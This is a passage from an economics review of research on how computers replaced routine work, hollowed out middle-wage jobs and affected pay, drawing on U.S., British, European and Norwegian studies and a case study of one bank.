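Women account for most of the change. Between 1970 and 1998, their average for interactive work rose from 28 to 60, while men's rose only from 61 to 64. Women's average for routine cognitive work fell from 58 to 42, and men's from 51 to 47. Women were staying in work longer and getting more education, and would probably have moved into management and the professions even without computers. When the economists analysed each sex separately, they found that routine work declined most in the industries that computerised fastest, among both women and men. But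 for women the link between computers and interactive work was too weak to distinguish from chance, even though this work had changed more than anything else in the data. The evidence that computers reduced routine work is therefore stronger than the evidence that they created the managerial work.

### Whether the change followed the computers

The earliest test is the comparison of 140 industries described in the first section. Autor and colleagues used the routine share of each industry's work in 1960 to predict its later rank in computer use:

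rank in 1997 = −24.56 + 1.85 × routine share in 1960

The slope of 1.85 means that an industry with a routine share 10 points higher ranked about 19 places higher on a scale from 1 to 100. The standard error is 0.48, so this is unlikely to be chance, but the routine share explains only about 10% of the variation in rank (R² = 0.10). The test shows only which industries bought computers, so the three economists then asked whether those industries changed the work their employees did.

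The next table gives their results for each decade. It compares two industries, one of which increased its computer use by 10 percentage points more per decade than the other, and shows the additional change in that industry's work, in centiles per decade. The computer use figures for every decade come from the 1984 and 1997 surveys, since there were no earlier ones.

| Type of task | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
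|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| Routine manual | +0.4 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| Nonroutine analytic | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Nonroutine interactive | +0.8 | +1.1 | +1.7 | +1.5 |

The 1960s column is the important one because few employers had computers then. If computers caused the later changes, industries that would computerise in the 1980s should not yet have looked different. None of the four figures for the 1960s is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the economists took this as support for their theory.

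The difference between the 1960s and the 1970s is good supporting evidence for routine work. The 1960s estimate for routine cognitive tasks is about a third of the 1970s estimate, and the estimates for routine manual tasks have opposite signs in the two decades. The difference is much less clear for nonroutine work, because the 1960s estimates are already 70 to 80% as large as those for the 1970s, and the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the two decades. Industries that later bought many computers may already have been hiring analysts and managers in the 1960s.

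Autor and colleagues tested whether the shift away from routine work was related to computers in particular or to equipment investment in general, using government accounts of what 42 broad industries invested in each decade. Spending on computers predicted the shift, while other capital investment explained little of it.

Another possibility is that these industries hired more college graduates, who did the kind of work graduates usually do. To test this, the economists compared people with the same level of education. Of the changes between 1980 and 1998 that computers could explain, about 92% of the decline in routine cognitive work and 78% of the rise in interactive work took place within education groups, but only 24% of the rise in analytic work did. High-school graduates in computerising industries also moved out of routine jobs. People who had not finished high school showed no clear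 shift, possibly because they lacked the training for other tasks. Unlike the college premium, these results show that computers changed the work done by people with the same level of education.

### How much of the demand for graduates this explains

Autor and colleagues estimated that their model could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for graduates. They first measured how the graduate share of employment varied with the five task scores across industries and occupations. They then estimated how much computers had changed the scores and converted those changes into additional demand for graduates, which came to about 2.3% a year. That is 60% of the total growth in relative demand, which they put at about 3.8% a year using Katz and Murphy's supply-and-demand model with σ at 1.4.

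The paper's abstract gives the period as 1970 to 1998 and attributes almost half of the effect to changes within occupations. But the calculation behind the 60% covers only 1980 to 1998, and changes within occupations account for just under 40% of the effect in it. For the whole period from 1970, the economists could measure only movement between occupations, through which computers account for 20 to 25% of the growth in demand. In a 2001 draft, Autor and colleagues had put the total at 30 to 40%, with more than half of it from changes within occupations. Such a large difference between versions shows that the estimate depends heavily on how the calculation is set up.

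The 60% relies on the changes that computers should have produced. When the economists used the changes they had observed instead, the explained part dropped to about 1.5% a year, or 40% of the total. All of that came from people moving between occupations after 1980. The changes inside occupations that the Dictionary's examiners recorded between the 1977 and 1991 editions added nothing, because a decline in routine cognitive work raised predicted demand for graduates while a decline in the mathematics scores lowered it. Other forces may have offset the effect of computers, or the estimate of that effect may be too high. The three economists called the exercise illustrative and acknowledged that it treats computer purchases as independent of the work an industry needed done.

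The task model also fails to explain why demand for graduates grew more slowly in the 1990s. By its estimates, computers raised that demand through movement between occupations by 0.7% a year in the 1980s and about 1% a year in the 1990s. Total growth in demand fell from 4.7% to 2.8% a year over the same period. Computers therefore account for a larger share of the growth in the 1990s, and something else must explain the slowdown.

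### What the scores miss

Studies of this kind depend on how well their scores measure each type of task. Mathematics is used to measure analysis in general, so writing a legal brief or diagnosing a patient counts for little, even though the economists list both as nonroutine tasks. Finger dexterity is used to measure repetitive manual work, but a dentist needs it as much as a packer does.

Autor and colleagues tested their choice of variables by measuring each type of task with a combination of four characteristics instead of one. The links with computers mostly kept the same direction. The link for routine manual work became statistically clear in all three decades from 1970, but the link for routine cognitive work was clear only in the 1990s. The link for interactive work was clear in the 1960s and slightly stronger then than in any later decade, which is a second reason to doubt that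 computers were behind the growth of managerial work. The three economists conceded that the choice of variables matters, and wrote that a survey designed for the purpose would have been a more complete test.

The other weakness is that the trends from 1960 to 1998 give every occupation its 1977 scores throughout, so they miss changes in the work done within each occupation. The US government's career handbook of 1976 described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 it described them as training new staff, doing research on the internet and taking on work that managers used to do. Case studies, including one of a bank that a later section describes, found similar changes.

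To measure some of the change in tasks within occupations, Autor and colleagues compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles for 470 occupations. Routine cognitive work declined most in the occupations where computer use spread fastest, and changes in the workers' education or sex did not explain this. Finger dexterity showed no such pattern. The Dictionary's examiners had updated only occupations covering 73% of employment, which they chose partly because they expected change, so the economists had to treat the rest as unchanged.

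Germany had better data because the survey behind the argument about pencils also asked workers what they did in their jobs. It surveyed new samples from 1979 to the late 1990s, so the answers did not depend on when an examiner last visited. In *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands*, Spitz-Oener (2006) found that West German occupations came to require more complex skills, and that the change was greatest in the occupations that computerised fastest. Changes in the content of occupations accounted for about 36% of the rise in the workforce's education. This is strong support from a country with different labour institutions, though workers may also have learned to describe their jobs in more impressive terms.

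No American survey offers the same detail, so *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2020) uses newspaper job advertisements. According to a 2019 draft by Atalay and colleagues, they took 7.8 million advertisements from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*, and counted words that indicate each type of task. For instance, "bookkeeping" and "measuring" counted as routine cognitive, and "negotiate" and "selling" as nonroutine interactive. They used a language model to add words that appear in similar contexts, including some that were garbled in scanning, such as "adverhslng".

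Between 1950 and 2000, words describing routine cognitive tasks fell from 1.89 to 0.85 per thousand words of job advertising, and words describing routine manual tasks fell from 0.97 to 0.06. Words for nonroutine analytic tasks rose from 2.77 to 5.88, and words for nonroutine interactive tasks rose from 5.06 to 7.39. In the main calculation, 88% of the change took place within job titles, and 12% came from some titles growing and others shrinking. The advertisements and the Dictionary broadly agree on people's movement between occupations, which both measure. Atalay and colleagues concluded that the Dictionary is a fair guide to how jobs differ at a given time but misses much of how they change.

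The 88% figure is less certain than the direction of the change. Factories still employed large numbers of machine operators in 2000, so the near-disappearance of words for routine manual tasks probably partly reflects how employers wrote advertisements. The newspapers carried relatively few advertisements for factory and building work. They also served New York and Boston, although recent online advertisements list only slightly different tasks for jobs there than for jobs elsewhere. Most importantly, the comparison starts in 1950, long before the office computer, and Atalay and colleagues did not use it to try to establish what caused the change. In related work that tracked mentions of 48 technologies, they found that new technology usually raised demand for analytic work relative to other work, though Microsoft Office was an exception.

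Estimates of how much changes in tasks contributed to earnings inequality can depend on whether researchers let the content of each occupation change. In an earlier draft, *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (2017), Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues examined the gap between men near the top and men near the bottom of the earnings distribution, which grew by 42 log points between 1960 and 2000. Changes in tasks accounted for 23 of those points when they let the content of each occupation change, but only 4 when they held it fixed. This accounting exercise does not show that the tasks caused the gap, but it suggests that studies using fixed task scores for each occupation can miss most of the connection.

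Some jobs changed far more than others. *Work has transformed in the United States* (Saenz, 2021), a summary for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that routine cognitive words in advertisements for cashiers fell from 4.3 per thousand in the 1950s to 1.4 in the 1990s, while words about dealing with people nearly doubled. Advertisements for estate agents hardly changed. Many people kept their job title after a computer took over part of their work, so a count of cashiers or secretaries cannot show how much adding up and typing passed to machines.

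## The decline of middle-wage jobs

Routine tasks were most common in middle-wage jobs. Bookkeeping and skilled machine work took precision and some training, so they had never been the worst paid. Nonroutine work was mostly at the two ends of the pay scale, with managers and lawyers at the top and cleaners and care assistants at the bottom. If computers replaced people in routine tasks, employment should have polarized, shifting from the middle towards both ends. Skill-biased technical change should instead have shifted employment from lower-paid to higher-paid jobs, with the lowest-paid jobs losing the most.

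Goos and Manning (2007), in *Lousy and lovely jobs*, used this reasoning to explain what had happened to work in Britain. In a draft of the article, Goos and Manning (2004) first checked where routine work lay on the pay scale. They divided American workers of 1983 into thirds by pay and applied the Dictionary scores that Autor, Levy and Murnane had used. In the middle third, 63% of workers had jobs that scored above average for routine cognitive work, and 58% had jobs that did so for routine manual work. Both shares were lower in the other two thirds. For mathematics, the measure of analytic work, the share was 17% in the lowest-paid third and 88% in the highest-paid. Nonroutine manual work was most common in the lowest-paid third.

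### How economists chart polarization

Most of the argument concerns one type of chart, which Hunt and Nunn (2019) describe and then criticise in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?* Researchers rank all occupations by average wage in a starting year and divide them into 100 groups, each with 1% of that year's employment. Small occupations share a group, while a large one, such as secretaries, can spread over as many as four. The researchers then plot how much each group's share of employment changed by a later year. A group near the bottom that grows from 1% of employment in 1980 to 1.3% in 2005 is plotted at +0.3. Because the shares always add up to 100%, gains in some groups must equal losses in others.

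The points are scattered, so researchers usually draw a smoothed curve through them. An upward slope would fit skill-biased technical change, and a U shape would fit polarization. *Automation and the middle class* (Siu and Jaimovich, 2019) describes the best-known curve for the United States, which covers 1980 to 2005. Occupations at the very bottom and from about the 60th percentile upwards gained share, while those in between lost it.

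Middle-wage jobs shrank as a share of American employment for decades before their number fell sharply. Autor (2014) reports in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs made up 60% of American employment in 1979, 49% in 2007 and 46% in 2012. The number of people in these jobs still grew in almost every decade up to 2007, but more slowly than total employment. The large absolute losses, of 5 to 15%, came between 2007 and 2012, during the recession and the weak recovery.

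### Britain and western Europe

Goos and Manning ranked about 370 British occupations by their median wage in 1979 and tracked their employment to 1999. Employment grew a lot in the best-paid fifth of jobs, grew a little in the worst-paid tenth, and shrank in the middle, so a graph of job growth against wages looked more like a J than a U. Seven of the ten fastest-growing occupations were relatively well paid, many of them in finance and business services. The other three were care assistants, educational assistants and hospital ward assistants. The occupations that shrank most were middle-wage manufacturing jobs.

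The pattern also appeared when Goos and Manning counted hours of work instead of people, so it did not come from the growth of part-time work. It appeared both among men and among women, and was stronger among men.

Computers explain the decline of middle-wage jobs better than the growth of low-wage ones. Clerical jobs fell as a share of employment within industries, even though employment was shifting toward service industries that used many clerks. Low-paid service jobs grew partly because of that shift toward services. Productivity rises faster in factories than in restaurants or nursing homes, so if people keep buying goods and services in similar proportions, a growing share of workers must provide the services. The economist William Baumol made this argument in 1967, and it does not depend on computers.

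To estimate how much polarization added to wage inequality, Goos and Manning kept wages in each job as they were in 1976 and changed only the number of people in each job. This accounted for 33% of the increase in the gap between middle and low wages by 1995, and 54% of the increase in the gap between high and middle wages. When they also let each job's median wage change, the shares rose to 51% and 79%.

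Pay in the worst jobs had fallen relative to pay in middling jobs, even though the number of worst jobs was growing and the number of middling ones was shrinking. If employers wanted more care assistants and fewer clerks, care assistants' relative pay should have risen. Goos and Manning found that the growing number of women in work could not explain the fall. A British government report, BIS's *Hollowing out and future of the labour market*, likewise found that wages had grown fastest in high-ranking jobs and slowest in low-ranking ones.

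*Explaining job polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) extended the work to 16 western European countries between 1993 and 2010. It sorted 21 broad occupations into three groups by average pay. The table gives Autor's summary of the direction of change in each group.

| Occupations | Examples | Share of employment, 1993–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight highest-paid | Managers, engineers, health professionals | Rose in all 16 countries |
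| Nine middling | Office clerks, machine operators, building trades | Fell in all 16 |
| Four lowest-paid | Shop assistants, carers, security guards | Rose in 14 of 16 |

In the other two countries the lowest-paid jobs also lost share, but less than middle-wage jobs did. The United States would rank near the middle of this list. Such similar changes in countries with very different unions, schools and minimum wages suggest a common cause, but the size of the changes varied, so there were probably other causes too. Goos and colleagues also plotted the figures year by year and found a steady trend, so the result does not depend on comparing a boom year with a slump.

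Middle-wage jobs could also have declined because firms moved routine work abroad. Software can do an invoice clerk's work, but so can an office in another country, and occupations that scored higher for routine work also tended to score higher for how easily firms could move them abroad (the correlation was 0.46). In a 2011 version of their study, Goos, Manning and Salomons concluded that the replacement of routine tasks was the most important factor, that offshoring played some part, and that changes in how countries set wages mattered little. Their evidence for the role of technology is indirect because they measured how routine each occupation was, not how many computers its employers bought.

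### American areas with more routine work

In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), Autor and Dorn compared places within one country. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. For each occupation they calculated an index of routine work from the Dictionary scores:

routine index = ln(routine score) − ln(abstract score) − ln(manual score)

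Occupations in the top third of this index counted as routine, and each zone's routine share was the proportion of its workers in those occupations in 1980. Over the next 25 years, zones with a higher routine share adopted more computers, and more of their less educated workers moved into service occupations such as cooking, cleaning and personal care. Pay at both ends of the scale grew more in these zones, and more graduates moved in.

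Autor and Dorn explained the growth of service jobs by consumers' preferences. Computers make many goods cheaper to produce, but people do not readily substitute more goods for a haircut or a restaurant meal. They therefore keep spending on services, and workers who lose routine jobs find work providing them. The timing supports this explanation, since service occupations' share of American employment was flat from 1959 to 1979 and began to grow quickly only after 1980.

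A temporary local condition, such as a factory boom, might have affected both a zone's routine share in 1980 and its later hiring. Autor and Dorn therefore used an *instrument*, a variable that predicts the routine share but should have no other connection with what happened after 1980. They predicted each zone's routine share from its mix of industries in 1950 and the share of each industry's workers in other states who did routine jobs that year. Suppose 40% of a zone's workers were in insurance, where half of the jobs in other states were routine, and 60% were in farming, where a tenth were. The zone's predicted routine share is then 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, or 26%. Using only this predicted part of the routine share, they still found that more routine zones gained more service jobs.

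Because the instrument is based on local industries in 1950, it rules out local events of the 1970s as the cause, and office computers cannot have influenced it. It is less useful for ruling out causes that persisted after 1950. Towns with many insurers and banks in 1950 often still had them in 1980, and they might have gained restaurants and cleaners because finance prospered, regardless of what happened to clerical jobs.

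### Industries that invested in ICT

Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen (2014), in *Has ICT polarized skill demand?*, measured the technology directly, using industry accounts for the United States, Japan and nine European countries from 1980 to 2004. The accounts recorded workers' education but not their occupation, so "the middle" here means people with a mid-level education, typically high-school graduates and those with some college. They calculated each education group's share of total pay in each industry and checked whether that share changed more in industries where ICT grew faster.

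Industries with faster ICT growth shifted their spending on pay from middle-educated to highly educated workers. In a working version of their study, which covered 208 pairs of country and industry, Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen (2010) measured ICT intensity as the value of an industry's ICT equipment and software divided by its value added. In industries where this ratio rose by one percentage point more, the highly educated group's share of pay rose by about 0.5 points more and the middle group's fell by about 0.8 points more. The least educated group's share showed no clear relationship with ICT, as one would expect if many of them did manual work that computers could not do. When the economists examined the 11 countries separately, faster ICT growth was associated with a decline in the middle group's share of pay in each one.

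Industries that imported and exported more also had a similar shift in pay. When Michaels and colleagues controlled for spending on research and development, this link with trade halved and was no longer statistically significant.

Michaels and colleagues estimated that information and communication technology (ICT) explains up to a quarter of the growth in demand for highly educated workers. In the working version, simple comparisons between industries attributed only 8.5 to 13.2% of that growth to ICT. The estimates rose to 22 to 28% when the researchers used American industries' ICT intensity in 1980 to predict later ICT growth in every country. This method should correct for errors in the ICT data, which tend to make the effect look too small. However, industries that already used many computers in 1980 may have been about to hire more graduates anyway. The researchers described their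 results mainly as correlations.

The study has two other limitations. First, adding a separate trend for each industry removed any clear effect of ICT, because the same industries had moved towards graduates in every country. The evidence therefore rests on comparing industries such as banking and farming, which differ in much besides computers. Second, the middle group's share of total pay rose by almost 9 percentage points on average over the period, because many more people finished secondary school. It began to fall only after 1998.

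### How well the curve fits

The Economic Policy Institute's *Don't Blame the Robots*, by Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt, is the most sustained criticism of the idea that job polarization explains American wages. Autor gave them his data and programs. They believe that inequality grew mainly because of government policy, an argument a later section examines.

One of their objections is that the smoothed curve hides how widely the points vary. Shierholz, in *Are the job polarization data robust?*, plotted all 100 groups for the 1990s, the decade that fits the theory best. A curve through them explained 17.6% of the variation in employment changes, or 18.4% when employment was measured in hours worked rather than number of workers. The theory predicts growth at the bottom and top and decline in the middle, but 12 of the bottom 33 groups shrank, 8 of the middle 34 grew, and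 8 of the top 33 shrank. For the 2000s, the curve explained only 7.2% of the variation.

These figures show that an occupation's wage is a poor guide to whether it will grow. They are weaker evidence against the idea that computers replaced routine work, because that idea is about an occupation's tasks, which wages indicate only roughly. For example, low-paid packers do routine work, while well-paid electricians mostly do not. Even in Shierholz's count, 72 of the 100 groups moved in the expected direction in the 1990s. But publishing the curve without the points makes the pattern look much tidier than it is, so Shierholz was right to ask for both.

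### Jobs and wages part company

Economists first became interested in polarization because it seemed to explain wages as well as jobs. In the 1990s, high wages pulled away from middle wages, while low wages stopped falling behind them. *The Polarization of Job Opportunities in the U.S. Labor Market* (Autor 2010) presented employment and wage growth as polarizing together.

Schmitt pointed out in *Job polarization in the 2000s?* that changes in jobs no longer explained changes in pay after 2000. Low-wage occupations then gained share while middle- and high-wage ones were flat or shrinking, so the curve of employment changes by wage level looked like an L. If changes in jobs drove changes in pay, low earners should have gained on middle earners, and high earners should have done no better than the middle. But between 2000 and 2007, inflation-adjusted wages grew by 2.6% near the bottom, 2.5%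 in the middle and 7.6% near the top.

Autor largely accepted this in 2014. He wrote that the U-shaped curve "came increasingly to resemble a downward ramp in the 2000s". The best-paid fifth of occupations had not gained share of employment between 1999 and 2007. He also wrote that economists should not generally expect job polarization to produce wage polarization "except in tight labor markets", when employers struggle to find staff.

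Autor defends the theory by pointing to how easily people can enter different jobs. Computers make lawyers and engineers more productive, and newcomers need years of training to compete with them, so their pay rises. Computers do little for a cleaner's productivity, and almost anyone can become a cleaner. When clerical and factory jobs disappear, some of the people who would have held them look for service work instead, which holds down its pay even while employers are hiring. Autor called this explanation a "strong hunch", and his own figures fit it. Pay in manual service jobs grew faster than pay in routine jobs in the 1980s and especially in the 1990s, when labour was scarce. From 2000 to 2007, manual service jobs grew faster than any others, but their pay mostly fell.

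Mishel (2014), in *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*, doubted that workers crowding into low-wage jobs could explain why low-wage occupations did about as well as middle-wage ones in the 1980s, much better in the 1990s and much worse in the 2000s. Part of the answer is that labour was scarce in the late 1990s. But using crowding to defend the theory makes it harder to test, because growth in low-wage jobs is then compatible with either rising or falling pay in them. To predict wages, the theory's users must also predict how many people will be looking for such work.

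The lack of growth in high-wage jobs needs a separate explanation. In the 1980s, the occupations that lost employment share were below about the 45th percentile of pay. The losses reached about the 55th percentile in the 1990s and above the 75th in the 2000s. Autor did not think computers had begun to take over professional work, because employers would then have bought more computers, but investment in computers and software fell by a percentage point of GDP between 2000 and 2002. He suspected that the dot-com collapse had reduced demand for skilled workers, but acknowledged that he had no strong evidence for this.

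### Ranking workers by their own wages

Hunt and Nunn make a more basic objection, that an occupation's average wage is a poor guide to what any one person in it earns. In 1983, only 3 of 330 American occupations had an average wage low enough to put a worker in the lowest-paid tenth. The chart's bottom tenth therefore includes many people who were not especially badly paid.

They sorted workers by their own hourly pay instead, using wage limits adjusted only for inflation. The limits split workers into four equal groups in 1979. By 2018, the top group (above $25.25 an hour in 2018 dollars) had grown to 35% of workers, and the bottom group ($11.71 or less) had shrunk to 18%. The middle two together fell from 50% to 47%, but on balance workers moved up rather than towards both ends. Men moved down through the groups in the 1980s, while women moved up steadily until the early 2000s.

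When the wage limits of each group are fixed, a general rise in pay shrinks the bottom group even if inequality doesn't change. Hunt and Nunn therefore also calculated that if workers' age and education had stayed as they were in 1979, the bottom group would have grown and the upper two would have shrunk, which is not polarization either. They also found that high wages had moved further above the median since 1973, while low wages had stayed about as far below it.

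This is strong evidence that American wages did not polarize over the whole period. Jobs may still have polarized, because a cleaner who gets a pay rise can leave the bottom wage group and still be a cleaner. Almost 70% of workers in the lowest-paid occupations were in the bottom wage group in the early 1970s, compared with 50% in 2018.

Hunt and Nunn also found that 86% of the increase in the variance of American hourly wages between 1973 and 2018 occurred within detailed occupations, so movement between occupations can have directly caused only a small part of it. In Britain, Goos and Manning had found that pay differences among workers of the same age, sex, industry and occupation accounted for only a third of the increase. The British result takes more characteristics into account, so the two are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that polarization explains less of the rise in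 inequality in the United States than in Britain.

Hunt and Nunn argued that much of the apparent growth in low-wage jobs came from a change in record-keeping. The Census Bureau revises its occupation codes every ten years, and the 2000 codes moved more workers into low-wage categories. After correcting for this, Hunt and Nunn found that the lowest-paid occupations' share of employment had no trend until about 2002, rose until 2012 and then fell back. *Job Polarization in the U.S.* (Lefter and Sand, 2011) had already found that, with consistent codes, the 1990s no longer looked more polarized than the 1980s. Hunt and Nunn concluded that computers could not have caused the polarization of jobs, because they had been spreading since long before 2002.

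That conclusion follows only if polarization means that low-wage jobs gain a larger share of all employment. Hunt and Nunn acknowledge that other researchers call it polarization if low-wage jobs simply do better than middle-wage ones, and they do not dispute that the middle shrank. A shrinking middle and a stable bottom fit well with what Autor, Levy and Murnane had expected, which was that computers would make little difference to manual work. The correction is more damaging to Autor and Dorn's further claim that computers caused low-wage service jobs to expand from the 1980s on.

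Rising education may also have hidden some polarization, in the form of an underlying shift towards low-wage jobs. Americans without a college degree became more likely to work in low-wage occupations, but there were fewer and fewer of them in the workforce. Hunt and Nunn concede that this explanation is possible and would be difficult to test.

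## How firms reorganised around computers

The task model predicts which tasks a computer will take over, but not how employers will divide the remaining tasks into jobs. In the 1990s, managers on two floors of one American bank installed the same system, but the resulting jobs, pay and savings differed.

### One bank, two departments

In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied one of the 20 largest banks in the United States, which they called Cabot Bank. They held 25 interviews over 15 months, watched people work and obtained the bank's staffing and pay records. The bank received 2.8 million paper cheques a day. The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits, and the upstairs department handled exceptions, such as cheques that would overdraw an account or that the customer had asked the bank to stop.

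In 1994 the bank began introducing digital imaging in both departments. A camera photographed each cheque, and staff on either floor could view the picture on a networked computer. Software also read the amounts, and by 1999 it could do so for about 57% of the cheques.

Downstairs, a "proof machine operator" had done all the work on a bundle of cheques. She removed the staples, typed in each amount, compared the total with the deposit slip and looked for the error if they differed. The three economists suspected that the bank had kept these tasks together because moving paper between desks was slow. Once the bank could send images of the cheques instantly, managers followed the equipment vendor's advice and split the remaining work into three jobs.

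| Job in 1998 | Work | Hourly pay | Workers per million cheques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque preparer | Removing staples, turning cheques the same way | $9.51 | 16 |
| Keyer | Typing amounts the software could not read | $10 plus a bonus for speed and accuracy | 15 |
| Image balancer | Finding out why a deposit did not add up | $11.00 | 22 |

In 1988 the bank had needed 67 operators per million cheques and paid them $10.03 an hour in 1998 dollars. It now needed 53 people, and their pay varied more, with the best keyers earning $13.50 an hour. Nobody lost a job, because the bank was taking over other banks and its cheque volume had almost tripled.

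Upstairs, each group of clerks had originally done one narrow job. One group handled overdrafts, another handled stop orders and a third checked signatures. A single large cheque could go to all three groups, and a clerk in each had to find it in a box. The customer might pay two fees, one of them by mistake. Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about the work, and decided to give each clerk a block of customer accounts and every kind of exception that arose on them. Clerks took 80 hours of training for the new job.

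The bank made this change before imaging was working upstairs. The number of clerks needed for 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530 by the end of 1995, which surprised the managers. With imaging, clerks no longer had to search for paper, and the number fell to 470 by the end of 1996. Reorganisation therefore accounted for 120 of the total reduction of 180 clerks, or two-thirds. Most clerks moved up a pay grade, and managers began to recruit college graduates. Average hourly pay rose from $10.64 in 1993 to $13.50 in 1998, but the later figure seems to include higher-grade staff whom the earlier one left out, which would exaggerate the increase.

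Autor and colleagues attributed the difference between the floors to how closely the tasks were connected. A clerk who sees a stop order can anticipate a mistaken overdraft charge on the same account, but removing staples does not help a clerk find an error in a deposit. Managers upstairs also cared more about customer service and wanted to make the jobs more interesting. Some other banks introduced imaging and kept the exceptions jobs narrow, so the technology did not force the managers' decision.

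Two-thirds of the saving came before the new technology did, which counts against the view that computers and reorganisation depend on each other. Cabot could apparently have made that saving in the 1980s. Its managers said they had been too busy absorbing other banks, and the economists thought reorganising might have become worthwhile only once imaging promised further savings. If so, the computer prompted a change that did not strictly need it. A study of one bank can't settle this, but it shows that comparing staffing before and after a computer arrives can easily lead researchers to credit the computer with savings that came from reorganisation.

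### Firms that changed both

Two changes are complements if each is worth more when a firm also makes the other. For example, new software might raise a firm's output by 2% on its own, and letting front-line staff make more decisions might raise it by 1%. If the two together raise output by 6%, a firm that buys only the software gets a third of the possible gain. One reason to expect these changes to be complements is that software can give a sales clerk information that only head office used to have, which she can use only if she is allowed to act on it.

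Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, looked for this pattern in data on several hundred large American firms. Firms that used more information technology also tended to give workers broader responsibilities, decentralise decisions and rely on self-managing teams. Firms that used more of the technology, or more of these practices, also tended to have more skilled staff. In the published version (2002), they reported that information technology had a larger effect on demand for labour in firms that had also reorganised in this way. They concluded that the combination of computers, reorganised work and new products had raised demand for skill, rather than computers alone. Tambe, Hitt and Brynjolfsson (2011), in *The Extroverted Firm*, later argued that decentralisation benefits a firm most when it helps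 the firm respond quickly to outside information, such as what customers want.

This could explain why industries with similar equipment changed by different amounts. But firms choose their computers, staff and management methods. An able chief executive may get all three right, and the firm would then do well even if none of them made the others more valuable.

*How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* (Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, 2007) reduced this problem by studying a single industry, the manufacture of valves for pipes. According to a 2006 draft, the study surveyed 212 American plants, about half of those with more than 20 employees, and asked about the product each plant had made most between 1997 and 2002. The central machine in these plants cuts metal under computer control. Better machines can do more kinds of cut, so a plant needs fewer of them to make the same valve.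 At one plant, a typical product took seven machines in 1980 and two in 2002. The study therefore used a fall in the number of machines per product as its measure of better technology.

Plants that upgraded typically went from about six machines to four or five. By the study's estimates, an upgrade of that size reduced setup time by about 34% and running time by about 21% (converted from logarithms). Automatic sensors reduced inspection time but not setup or running time, and the new cutting machines did not reduce inspection time. This pattern is good evidence that the equipment itself mattered, because better management would probably have sped up every stage.

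Faster setup also changed what the plants sold. An eight-hour setup adds two hours to each valve in a custom order of four, but less than five minutes to each valve in a catalogue batch of 100. Halving the setup time saves an hour on each custom valve and less than three minutes on each catalogue one. As expected, plants that bought new computer-controlled machines were more likely to shift from catalogue products towards custom orders.

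The same plants more often reported that operators needed programming, problem-solving and engineering knowledge. On average, these plants added one operator of computer-controlled machines and cut 14 other production workers. They were also more likely to introduce technical training, teams and shop-floor meetings. Bartel and colleagues found no significant evidence that new machines saved more time in plants that had also introduced training, although training by itself was associated with faster setup. The valve study therefore shows that plants changed machines and work practices together, but it does not show that each made the other more productive. It measured only the time taken to make one product, so it could have missed benefits across the whole plant.

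### Broadband in Norway

The strongest test of whether such technology causes changes in pay and productivity is Norway's broadband rollout, which the first section mentioned as close to an experiment. In the late 1990s Norway's parliament decided to bring broadband to the whole country at a uniform price, but because of limited money and difficult terrain, the network reached some municipalities years before others. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) used these delays to estimate broadband's effects.

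They combined tax and employment records, wage surveys and company accounts for 2001 to 2007 with yearly figures on the share of households in each of 428 municipalities that could get broadband. They then compared how pay changed in a municipality as broadband arrived with how it changed over the same years in places where coverage grew less. This removes the effects of lasting differences between towns and of changes that affected all of Norway. The comparison would still mislead if broadband had gone first to places where graduates' pay was about to rise, but they found no sign of this. The timing of broadband's arrival was unrelated to earlier growth in wages and employment. Broadband initially spread faster in more urban areas, but allowing for separate urban trends barely changed the results.

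The table shows the estimated effect of going from no coverage to full coverage.

| Education | Hourly wage | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| College degree | +2.0% | +2.3 points |
| High-school diploma | −0.8% (could be chance) | +0.4 points (could be chance) |
| No diploma | −1.1% | −0.4 points (could be chance) |

The effect on firms was larger. Akerman and colleagues estimated that in areas with no broadband, a firm that spent 1% more on graduate labour raised its output by about 0.14%. With full coverage, the increase was about 0.21%. For non-graduates, the figure fell from 0.58% to 0.55%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

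These estimates cover all firms, whether or not they subscribed. Each additional 10 percentage points of coverage led only about 2.3% of firms to subscribe. To estimate the effect on those firms, Akerman and colleagues used coverage as an instrument for adoption. When a firm adopted broadband, the elasticity rose from about 0.07 to 0.26 for graduates and fell from about 0.66 to 0.53 for non-graduates. This method also assumes that coverage affected firms only through their own connections, so the economists tested several other ways it could have affected them. The results held among firms that sell on world markets, so a change in what Norwegian households bought does not explain them. They also held when telecoms and IT companies were excluded, and adoption did not coincide with a general increase in the use of computers.

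Broadband raised pay most in jobs with many abstract tasks and lowered it in jobs with many routine ones, even among people with the same education. The number of manual tasks in a job made no difference to broadband's effect on pay. Autor, Levy and Murnane's theory predicts this pattern, and here the evidence comes from a technology whose arrival employers did not control.

Overall, a 10-percentage-point increase in coverage raised the output firms produced from the same inputs by about 0.4%. Only about a fifth of the increase in graduates' productivity went into their wages, at least in the short run, so firms kept most of the gain.

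The study gives causal evidence that broadband favoured graduates. The Norwegian records contain nothing about teams, job design or who made decisions, so the study gives no evidence that firms had to reorganise to benefit from broadband. The first firms to subscribe were larger or more productive and already had many graduates and computers, so broadband might have done less for the others.

### Why the gains took so long

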